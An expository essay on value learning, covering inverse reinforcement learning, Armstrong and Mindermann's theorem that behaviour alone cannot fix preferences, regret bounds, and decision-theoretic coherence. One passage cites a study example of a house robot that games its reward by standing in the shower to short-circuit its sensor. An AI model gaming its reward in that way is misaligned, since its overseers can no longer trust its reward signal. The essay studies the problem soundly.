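# Whether rationality assumptions can rule out anti-rational or arbitrary preferences in value learning

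## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Value learning means inferring what a person wants so that an AI system can act on it. Most of the evidence is behaviour, such as the route someone drives, which of two answers they pick, or the chore they put off. But behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the result. A man who orders the same bad lunch every day may like it, or he may never have read the rest of the menu. He may also detest it and reliably choose what he detests. Nobody would believe that last explanation, but his orders are consistent with all three.

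Rationality assumptions describe how people's preferences lead to their actions, for instance that people mostly choose what serves their goals. The open question is which of these assumptions rule out absurd interpretations of behaviour, and what else an observer has to believe about human minds to arrive at the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither complete knowledge of someone's behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations is enough to determine what that person wants.

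### Why not just copy people?

Imitation learning avoids the problem by not inferring what people want. It trains a system to do what people do in the same situation, which doesn't require assuming that they choose well, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But the system also copies people's mistakes. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Mimicry may be good enough for driving across town, but not for designing a city or running a company if the reason for using an AI system is to get better decisions than the available experts make. To improve on a person, a system needs some account of which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard. A model of the person's errors provides that account, which is why Christiano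 calls it "the main affair".

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes outplayed everyone in the data. Low-temperature sampling makes this possible. The model plays its most probable moves more often than the players did, so the other players in effect outvote any one player's blunder. According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), this requires the errors to be uncorrelated, but human errors are often correlated. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, such as loss aversion and inconsistency over time, so the same kind of vote would not remove a bias that the people share.

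Inferring what someone wants also helps predict what they will do in new surroundings. A preference for quick, flat, safe roads carries over to a new city, where a record of turns taken in the old one is no help. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". According to Rawat and Rust, the developers of Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, covering trade-offs among traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%.

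### Policies, rewards and planners

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, a state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an action is one of the things the agent can do there. A policy, π, gives the action the agent takes in every state. A human's policy is enormous, because it includes what the person would do in circumstances that never arise and because a state can contain the whole history so far. A reward function, R, gives each action in each state a number for how much the agent values it.

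Between the two stands the planner, p, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. It holds all of the agent's rationality, bias and error. Give a chess master's planner the goal of winning and out come strong moves; give it the goal of losing quickly and out come skilfully terrible ones. A beginner's planner turns the same two goals into muddle. In this scheme a person is a pair (p, R), and the pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if

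$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann deliberately make the generous assumption that the observer knows the policy π perfectly. Such an observer can already predict every action, so further observation cannot remove any remaining doubt about p and R.

Regret puts a price on getting R wrong. It is the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

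Here V^π is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows π, and V* is the most any policy could achieve from there. The same formula measures how far people fall short of their own goals and how much they lose when an AI system acts for them on a mistaken guess.

### Running the planner in reverse

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the standard way to compute a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. Dynamic discrete choice, a closely related approach in economics, has the same mathematical basis.

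The equation p(R) = π has two unknowns. IRL algorithms therefore fix p by assumption and solve for R. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumed link between reward and behaviour a behavioural model, and the ones in common use are few. Ng and Russell's is optimal choice: the agent always takes a best action. Since people plainly don't, many later algorithms assume Boltzmann-rational choice instead, or a near variant of it that adds a bonus for unpredictability. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses better options more often, according to

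$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a')\big)}$$

where Q*(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter β sets how consistent the agent is. If a choice has no later consequences, Q* is simply the reward of the option, which gives the one-step rule that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses, with β anywhere from 0 upwards. Suppose two cafés are worth 2 and 1 to somebody. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At β = 1 the better café gets 73% of the visits, at β = 3 it gets 95%, and as β grows without limit the choice becomes optimal.

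Boltzmann rationality is still the field's default model of imperfect choice, as Pitis (2026) notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. It underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers. Pitis also shows which axioms one has to accept to arrive at it, including that the relative odds of two actions depend only on the difference in their values, and that the better action always has the higher probability. Pitis proposes these axioms as rules for designing agents, so they are not evidence about how people behave. Anyone who adopts the formula also assumes, through the second axiom, that behaviour tends towards what the agent values, which is the point in dispute here.

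Even if people do lean toward higher-reward actions, the formula allows for only one kind of mistake. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise, which leaves no room for bias in a particular direction. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting their login passwords and having to reset them. An IRL algorithm given this person's keystrokes might infer that they intend to reset passwords. In another of their examples, a person walks to a café that has already closed, and an algorithm that assumes the person knows the opening hours would infer that they like walks.

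### An agent with three buttons

Wrong assumptions about p lead to wrong conclusions about R, and even a lot of data may not reveal that the assumptions are wrong. Armstrong built a very small agent, H, to show why.

H's world has three buttons. H can press B(0) or B(1), and an outsider can press X. H starts by pressing B(0). Each time the outsider presses X, H switches to the other button and keeps pressing it until the next press of X. After a large number of turns, H shuts off. This describes H completely, and three reward functions fit it well.

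One of them, R(0), counts presses of B(0). Under R(0), H wants B(0), and X overrides H as coercive brain surgery would override a person. R(1) counts presses of B(1). Under R(1), H wanted B(1) all along and X frees H to pursue it, which Armstrong compares to a release from annoying social obligations. R(2) counts presses of B(0) while the number of X presses so far is even, and presses of B(1) while it is odd. Under R(2), H is rational throughout, and X changes what H enjoys. Each reward is paired with its own planner, and all three pairs produce the same policy.

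H's behaviour doesn't determine which of these rewards is real, but the choice among them matters. Suppose there are 100 turns and the outsider presses X once, after turn 50. H therefore presses each button 50 times. Its regret is 50 out of a possible 100 if its real reward is R(0) or R(1), and zero if it is R(2). A helpful machine that settled on R(1) and pressed B(1) on all 100 turns would earn H 100 if R(1) is real, 50 if R(2) is, and nothing if R(0) is.

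Readers of the original version of the essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, objected that H is too simple to want anything. One saw more agency in a thermostat, and another described a retractable pen and asked what its values were. They have a point, since H doesn't foresee or compare anything. Armstrong replied that many human values, the ones people haven't examined much, behave rather like H and its buttons. He also discussed an example from the comments, a chess program that holds on to its bishops. The program might be trying to keep its bishops, or it might be trying to win but have a programming error that makes it overvalue them. This second reply seems better because a chess program does look ahead and weigh outcomes, yet both interpretations remain possible.

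### Three kinds of ambiguity

IRL researchers have known since Ng and Russell's paper that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and most of that ambiguity is milder than H's. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished the ambiguity that is harmless from the ambiguity that can be resolved.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change how an optimal agent behaves in any environment. Amin and Singh prove this and compare it to counting in dollars or in cents. If an agent's reward is the same everywhere, however, any behaviour is optimal for it, so no experiment can rule out total indifference. Amin and Singh therefore don't require their algorithm to recognise indifferent agents. This is sensible, but it is an assumption about what agents are like,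 not a conclusion from the data.

Observing an agent in too few environments leaves its reward ambiguous, but this can be fixed by observing it in more. Amin and Singh picture an agent in a maze that takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is rewarding too and happens to lie on the way. More data from the same maze can't settle which. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that in a fixed environment some freedom in the reward remains however rich the data. Roughly, one can add a bonus for entering any state and subtract it on leaving without changing the agent's behaviour. Moving the maze's walls helps. In a second maze the agent turns out to value y, and in a third it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11, which begins to show how much it values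 each.

If the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will, inferring the agent's preferences takes few experiments. Amin and Singh's algorithm first has the agent choose between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates each round until it finds the best and worst states. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble over those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. For d states and a precision of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε).

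Every step of this procedure infers that y is worth more to the agent because the agent went to y. That inference holds for an optimal agent, which Amin and Singh assume. Without that assumption, the agent's choice in the third maze could mean that it values y or that it plans badly beyond ten steps. One could remove y and see whether the agent now walks the eleven steps to x. If it does, bad long-range planning doesn't explain the choice, but y might still have distracted it.

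Armstrong and Mindermann add this as a separate kind of ambiguity, unknown rationality. They warn that observing the agent in many tasks need not resolve it and that the resulting regret can be almost arbitrary. More environments reveal more of the policy, but the competing pairs of planner and reward function agree on the entire policy. Christiano makes the same point with what he calls the easy goal inference problem, in which the task is to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He regards even this problem as wide open. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem explains much of the difficulty, since it shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

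Of the pairs this allows, two types cause the most trouble. In the first, the person plans perfectly in pursuit of arbitrary goals, and the reward function is whatever makes each of their actions optimal. On that reading, the forgetful typist loves resetting passwords, and no one ever makes a mistake. In the second, the person's goals are as orderly as anyone's, but their planner is anti-rational, meaning that it does for a reward R what a competent planner would do for −R. A woman who eats when she is hungry would then want to go hungry and fail at every meal. Amin and Singh's algorithm would return her reward function with its sign reversed, and nothing in the series of experiments would reveal the error. Assuming that people are good at getting what they want rules out this second reading but not the first, in which the typist's planning is perfect.

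## Why behaviour alone fits every reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, prove in one line the theorem that lets in both of these readings. In symbols, their Theorem 1 states that for every π and R there is a p such that

$$p(R) = \pi$$

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π for the given R, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

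The theorem doesn't depend on the trick of using a planner that ignores its input. Another planner could return π when given R and the best possible policy when given any other reward function. Its output depends on its input, and it plans perfectly for every reward function but one, yet it still maps R to π. One can reasonably object that no human mind works like that, but the objection relies on a belief about human minds that doesn't come from π.

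Behaviour excludes no reward function, and it excludes only those planners that can't return the observed policy π for any reward function. For example, if a man eats lunch every day, his planner can't be one that makes him skip lunch regardless of what he wants.

### Three pairs for anybody

Theorem 1 guarantees only that some planner exists for each reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct specific planner-reward pairs that fit any agent, using only the agent's policy. These pairs are degenerate because they contain no information about the agent's biases or mistakes.

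The simplest pair that fits a person's policy π combines a planner that returns π for every reward function with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann call this planner indifferent. The pair fits the person's behaviour even though it attributes no preferences to them.

Another pair uses a greedy planner, p_g, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward and ignores what comes later. Its reward function pays the person for doing what they do:

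$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In every state, the greedy planner picks the only action with reward 1, so it reproduces π. No step can give a reward above 1, so π also maximises long-term reward, and a fully rational planner would fit just as well. Under this interpretation, a forgetful typist who keeps resetting passwords does so because they love resetting them.

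The last pair reverses two signs. Any planner p can be negated in the way that turns a competent planner into an anti-rational one, by setting (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Applying this to the greedy pair gives a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward function that assigns −1 to every action the person takes. This would mean that people always take actions they hate.

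The same reversal works on the intended pair, the one people would judge a reasonable account of the person. Its negative reverses every goal but keeps a full record of the person's biases, so it isn't degenerate. Whether a mind could work that way and whether simplicity counts against any of these pairs are separate questions. On simplicity, the degenerate pairs add only a few lines of code to a program for π.

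### Lunch and an evening

Suppose a man makes two decisions a day. At lunch, eating is worth 1 to him and skipping the meal is worth 0. In the evening, exercise is worth 1 and television 0.4. The benefit of television is immediate, but the benefit of exercise comes later, and he counts delayed benefits at 30% of their worth. Exercise therefore counts for 0.3 when he decides, and television for 0.4. He eats lunch and watches television. Assume this description of him is true, so the four values and the 30% planner are the intended pair.

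The other pairs fit his day equally well. The indifferent planner returns "eat, watch television" by construction. In the greedy pair, eating and television each have a reward of 1 and the alternatives have 0, so the greedy planner picks eating and television. If the planner and the reward are both negated, eating and television each have a reward of -1 and the alternatives still have 0. The negated planner picks the lowest reward, so it also chooses eating and television.

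In the negative of the intended pair, the reward function sets eating at −1, skipping lunch at 0, exercise at −1 and television at −0.4. The planner still counts delayed effects at 30%, which changes exercise to −0.3, but it always picks the option with the lower value. He therefore eats at lunch, because −1 is lower than 0, and watches television in the evening, because −0.4 is lower than −0.3.

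The last column shows what he gets, measured by his real values, if an AI system takes over both decisions and maximises whichever reward function it has inferred.

| Reward function the AI maximises | What the AI chooses for him | What it is worth to him |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | Lunch and exercise | 2 |
| Reward for following his policy | Lunch and television | 1.4 |
| Negative of the reward for following his policy | No lunch, exercise | 1 |
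| Negative of the intended reward | No lunch, television | 0.4 |
| Zero reward | Anything | 0.4 to 2 |

He earns 1.4 without any help, and only an AI with the intended reward reliably improves on that. An AI rewarded for following his policy repeats what he would have done anyway, including his mistakes. An AI with the negative of that reward gets him off the sofa, but it also keeps him from having lunch, because it opposes everything he does. If the AI has the zero reward and tosses a coin for each decision, he earns 1.2 on average.

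Watching him for longer wouldn't help, because each pair can be extended to fit a new decision. If the third decision is whether to spend or save a bonus, R_π gains an entry that rewards whichever he chooses, and the negated pairs gain the same entry with the sign changed.

Experiments can resolve some of the ambiguity in his evening. An observer who knows about the 30% learns from one evening only that exercise is worth less than about 1.33 to him, because 30% of anything higher would beat television. The observer could then offer him duller and duller programmes until he exercises instead. He switches when the programme's value falls to 0.3, and dividing that by 30% gives the correct value of 1 for exercise. An observer who assumes that he plans perfectly would conclude from the same experiment that exercise is worth 0.3 to him and that he is right to prefer television.

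Armstrong and Mindermann find the same pattern in a study by Owain Evans and colleagues, who simulated agents choosing among vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. Some agents were merely noisy, some gave in to a nearby doughnut shop without foreseeing it, and some foresaw it. Each type either knew which restaurants were open or didn't, which made six possible planners. The algorithm considered only these six, and it inferred the planner and part of the reward fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann find this unsurprising, because none of the six was anti-rational. Even so, one finding was only that either the agent's choices are very noisy or the agent doesn't foresee its own temptation. A reward function that hardly varies from one restaurant to the next can mimic noise, so the data narrowed down the combinations of planner and reward without settling the reward.

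### What the worst case costs

A second theorem shows that an AI that cannot identify the reward also cannot fall back on a cautious policy that is acceptable under every candidate. Armstrong and Mindermann adapted it from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots whose reward signal is unreliable. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. The robot might conclude that the shower reading is false and bake cakes instead, but as far as it can tell, the cake reading might be the false one and the shower reading accurate. If any true reward may lie behind any reading, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

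In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the thing that arrives corrupted is the person's policy. It is a distorted copy of the policy that would be best for them, and the planner does the distorting. Let ρ be the policy the AI adopts on the person's behalf. Its total reward under −R is the negative of its total reward under R, so when one adds its regret under R to its regret under −R, the terms containing ρ cancel:

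$$\text{Reg}(\rho, R) + \text{Reg}(\rho, -R) = V_R^{*} + V_{-R}^{*}$$

The best policy for −R is the worst one for R, so the right-hand side is the distance between the best and worst results possible under R. The AI's choice of ρ only divides this distance between the two regrets, and at least one of them must come to half of it or more. Choosing the R for which the distance is greatest gives the theorem:

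$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\rho, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\rho', R} \text{Reg}(\rho', R)$$

For the man above, the best day is worth 2 and the worst 0.4, so his regret under the intended values and his regret under their negative always add up to 1.6. If he chooses lunch and exercise, his regret is 0 under the intended values and 1.6 under the negative. If he chooses lunch and television, the regrets are 0.6 and 1. If he tosses a coin for each decision, his expected regret is 0.8 under both.

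Armstrong and Mindermann let rewards range from −1 to 1, and the most he could lose in a day under any such reward function is 4. Any fixed pair of choices risks losing all 4, while tossing the coin risks losing 2, which is exactly the bound. If the AI has to take every reward function seriously, it can do no better than toss the coin. Watching him first doesn't change this, because by Theorem 1 his behaviour rules out none of these reward functions.

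This is a worst case, though, and it treats −R the same as R, however unlikely −R is. If we think there is a one-in-a-million chance that he secretly hates lunch and exercise, we can help him get both with almost no expected loss. The theorem shows that this probability must come from something other than his behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues also see their result as a reason to specify how the observed reward is connected to the true one. They call the result unsurprising, because allowing every possible corruption leaves effectively no connection between the two. All their positive results assume a limit on the corruption, for instance that reward readings are accurate in certain states, such as back in the lab, and that only a limited number of other states are corrupt. Even then, a robot that reasons carefully about which readings to distrust can suffer close to the maximum regret. The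 equivalent for people would be to assume that some of their choices, perhaps what to eat for lunch, reflect their preferences, and to use those choices to interpret the rest.

### Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to a problem in moral philosophy. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second follow from the first. In Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison, the person's behaviour is the "is" and the person's reward function is the "ought". To get from one to the other, an observer needs an assumption about how the reward influences the behaviour, which is to say an assumption about the planner. Bayes' rule shows where it enters:

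$$P(R \mid \pi) \propto P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(R)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with reward R would behave this way, and calculating it requires a planner. Compatible planner-reward pairs produce identical observations, so no observation could suggest an assumption that favours one pair over another. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call such an assumption normative.

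The comparison with Hume's is-ought gap fits the logic of the argument better than its subject. What a person wants is arguably a fact about them, and it doesn't settle what anyone ought to do, as when a poisoner wants his victim dead. Hume's gap is also supposed to remain when all the facts are known, whereas Theorem 1 uses only one kind of fact, the policy. If wanting is a psychological state, the missing premise might be a fact about minds rather than a value judgement.

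Armstrong doesn't think this matters much. In *Is my result wrong*, a later essay on the theorem, he describes disagreements in which he says that B doesn't follow without A, and the other person answers that A is obviously true. He regards these as differences of emphasis, since both sides accept A and therefore B. That seems right as long as both sides mean the same thing by A. If they don't, it matters whether evidence could decide between their versions of A.

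### Predicting people without knowing what they want

People's behaviour is still predictable under Theorem 1, since anyone who knows the man's policy can forecast how he will spend his evening without deciding whether he enjoys it. In economics, the counterpart of imitation learning is the reduced-form model, which summarises behaviour without inferring preferences.

Rawat and Rust point out that such models can predict the effects of some policy changes if governments have varied the policy enough in the past. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has varied the rate little, so past behaviour is little guide to what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore estimated what Danish car buyers want and simulated their choices under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off,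 raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The government could in principle test the revenue prediction by changing the tax. The finding that citizens would be better off also depends on the assumption that car buyers choose what is good for them.

People's everyday success at working out what others want and predicting what they will do does not refute the theorem, though many readers reject it for that reason. Armstrong explains this success by saying that humans share one faculty for guessing each other's preferences and another for turning those guesses into predictions. The two evolved together and vary little from person to person, so the guesses mostly agree and the predictions mostly come true. These shared faculties are themselves the assumption that the theorem calls for. Successful predictions can't support that assumption over its rivals, because the negative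 of the intended pair would have predicted the same behaviour. Hearing someone confirm a guess doesn't help either, because the confirmation is also behaviour that every compatible pair reproduces.

One commenter on the essay compares values to the files on a computer. A complete simulation of the hardware would predict the computer's behaviour without mentioning files, but thinking in terms of files is better for a quick, approximate prediction. The commenter adds that changing a few words in Armstrong's argument would turn it into a proof that computers have no files. The comparison is a good reason not to read the theorem as showing that people have no values, but it doesn't supply the missing assumption. The commenter agrees that someone still has to specify how values, or files, relate to anything observable.

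Unlike the observer in the theorem, real observers don't know the agent's whole policy. They have to extrapolate, which can fail even when they know the agent's goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an AI's past behaviour implies about its choices in a new environment, assuming that it competently maximises a known measure of success.

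In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned the effects of both correctly. It then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything observed so far, but the first treatment is better for these patients in one model and worse in the other. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI might rate the second treatment anywhere from 0.4 worse than the first to 0.8 better. Prediction tends to be easier when the new condition was already common among the earlier patients. Otherwise, an observer who knows the AI's goal, and knows that it pursues that goal as well as it can, may still be unable to predict which treatment it will choose, because its past choices don't reveal what it believes about the drug.

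## Arbitrary preferences, and why coherent choice does not exclude them

Bellot and colleagues could assume that their medical AI pursues its goal competently. Suppose an observer assumed the same about people, with no allowance for error, so that whatever someone does is the best available way to get what they want. The planner p in p(R) = π is then perfectly rational, which rules out every anti-rational planner and leaves only the reward function R unknown.

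Unfortunately, we needed to identify the reward function, and a reward for following one's own policy still fits everybody. But calling someone rational usually means more than this. We also expect their preferences to be coherent, and one might hope that a love of resetting passwords would not cohere with a person's other preferences. Decision theorists have specified precisely what coherence requires.

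### Four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard axioms in the 1940s. The axioms concern preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with known odds. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
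- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two the person prefers.

If a person's preferences obey all four, there is a way to give every outcome o a number u(o), its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

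$$EU(L) = \sum_i P_L(o_i)\, u(o_i)$$

The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

These axioms exclude most patterns of choice, but they don't restrict which outcomes a person can prefer. If a person is never indifferent between any two of ten outcomes, there are about 35 trillion ways they could choose within the 45 pairs. Only about 3.6 million of these, or roughly one in ten million, are transitive. But each outcome comes first in a tenth of the transitive rankings, so if one of the outcomes is being scalded, 362,880 coherent rankings put it first.

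The axioms are also false of people, at least on an ordinary description of the outcomes. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so by independence their preference should have stayed the same. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cite experiments in which people reliably violate independence in problems of this type, and others which suggest that they habitually violate transitivity.

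The people who do this are easy to defend. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret. If these are two different outcomes, the choices are coherent. Utilities of 1.2 for five million, 1 for one million, 0 for nothing and −2 for nothing with regret fit both choices. That seems a fair description of how many people feel. But allowing this distinction means the observer can't tell whether someone has broken the axioms without first deciding which outcomes are the same.

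### Preferences over whole histories

The most permissive decision is to treat any difference in what has happened so far as a difference in outcome. The reward for following a policy π can then be defined on histories instead of states. It gives 1 for each action that π would take after the history so far, which makes any policy π optimal. This reward must be changed if the agent's choices affect how long it keeps going. Suppose π switches a machine off at the third of 100 possible steps, which ends the run. Following π yields a total of 3, while an agent that skipped the switch could collect reward for up to 97 more steps. Giving reward only while the whole history so far agrees with π fixes this, because an agent that skips the switch then gets a total of only 2.

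The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against a common argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals because they will be coherent. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* sets out his two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal. Knowing only that a system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't tell us that it has a goal. For example, a robot whose motors run off a random number generator just twitches, but its behaviour maximises a utility function that ranks that exact history of twitches first. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the general point that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour.

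The *Comment* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. If such a connection exists, it most plausibly arises through selection.

Training that scores a system on the outcome it reaches gives a low score to one that goes in circles, and animals that wasted energy that way left fewer descendants. The systems and animals that remain therefore tend to behave as if they ranked outcomes. This is a good argument, but it relies on the premise that scores, or numbers of descendants, depended on outcomes. An observer who uses it is drawing on knowledge of where minds come from, which the axioms don't contain.

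In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses an informal test for goals that doesn't depend on the axioms. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream among its goals. The twitching robot rightly fails this test, but applying the test still requires someone to decide which outcomes count as similar.

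### Going round in a circle

A reader of the essay in which Armstrong introduced the three buttons suggested identifying people's mistakes by looking for trades that leave them worse off by their own standards. In the reader's example, a man trades an A and an E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A. He has his A back but has lost an E. Later he accepts ten Es for an A, so he apparently does value Es. The reader concluded that the man neglects things of small value or is too eager to trade.

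Write v for what each token is worth to him. If he made all three trades willingly and correctly, then

$$v(A) + v(E) \leq v(B) \leq v(C) \leq v(A)$$

and so v(E) can't be above zero. If an E is worth anything to him, at least one of the trades was a mistake. Ten rounds would cost him ten Es, which he accepts as the price of an A.

This argument works only if trading has no value in itself. If the man gets value t from each trade, the three trades are coherent whenever v(E) is at most 3t. Similarly, someone who spends a Saturday haggling at a flea market and comes home with the same lamp and a little less money may have enjoyed the haggling enough to justify the loss. An observer could test this explanation by offering the man an A for an identical A. If he declines, he doesn't enjoy trading as such, though he might still enjoy trading for something different. The observer can refute each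 such explanation in turn, but there is always another preference over histories that would explain the trades.

The diagnosis also assumes that he wants the tokens. Suppose they are a nuisance to him, with an E worth −1, an A −10.5, a C −10.8 and a B −11. He begins at −11.5, and the first trade takes him to −11. The next two take him to −10.8 and −10.5, and exchanging the A for ten Es brings him to −10. He gets no pleasure from trading, but every trade reduces the nuisance. Putting a bin beside him to see whether he throws the tokens away would be a sensible check, but if he ignored it, his choices would still be coherent if he also disliked using bins.

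### When two outcomes are the same

The philosopher John Broome turned this difficulty into a general argument in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). David Hume had written that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. An extreme Humean, in Broome's terms, holds that rationality places no limits on preference. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational but adds that some combinations are. Intransitive preferences are one such combination. Another is to prefer A's result to B's but prefer doing B, if one has no intrinsic preference between doing A and doing B. That last condition raises the same issue as the flea market example.

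Broome's example, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs, is a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. Offered mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering. This looks like a cycle. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas there is nothing cowardly about passing up Rome. So there are two ways of staying at home, and he ranks his four outcomes without any inconsistency:

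$$H_{\text{not Rome}} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ H_{\text{not mountaineering}}$$

Anyone can use this defence. If we label each outcome with the alternative the person turned down, the three choices contain six different outcomes, each of which occurs in only one choice. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an outcome. None do here, so it excludes no pattern of choices. Maurice may have some preference between his two ways of staying at home, but nobody can offer him that choice, because each includes his having turned down a different alternative.

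Forbidding such distinctions altogether would be a mistake. Mamou repeats the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one because the host gets the other. Anyone who treated taking the large apple as the same outcome whether or not it left the host with the small one would have to call the guest's choices irrational.

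Broome considers two ways to separate Maurice's case from the guest's, if they need separating. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The second allows any distinction but requires the person to be indifferent wherever the difference gives no reason for a preference. Under either rule, transitivity can rule out some patterns of preference. But both rules also make some preferences irrational in themselves, which no Humean can accept. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean has to become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

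James Dreier, in *Rational preference* (1996), tried to solve the problem by judging Maurice by his own preferences. According to Mamou, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about the relation between mountaineering and the alternative of staying at home. If he does, his choices are rational. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or doesn't care, they are irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice prefers staying at home, with Rome as the alternative, to mountaineering. Mamou objects with the example of a woman who makes the same three choices for another reason. Rome makes her homesick only when she could have stayed at home. She fails the test because she prefers skiing to being at home in any circumstances, yet her choices seem no less reasonable than Maurice's.

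Mamou replies to Broome that decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the person, and does not assess whether that description is a good one. The moderate Humean can then keep transitivity and apply it to the outcomes as the person sees them. This seems right as a defence of the moderate Humean, but it doesn't help someone trying to work out what Maurice wants from his travel bookings, because part of their task is to find out what is relevant to him.

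### Behaving like a maximiser and being one

Suppose an observer has somehow settled which outcomes are the same, and a person's choices among them obey every axiom. The theorem then supplies a utility function, but Meacham and Weisberg argue that it gives no reason to think this function describes what the person wants. They point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it is still a machine.

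In Meacham and Weisberg's main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, but he keeps choosing what makes her safe. The theorem assigns utilities based only on his choices, so they are the same as before the blow. One can object that no mind could be in such a state. They answer that this is an additional claim about how desires produce choices, and that it needs its own evidence.

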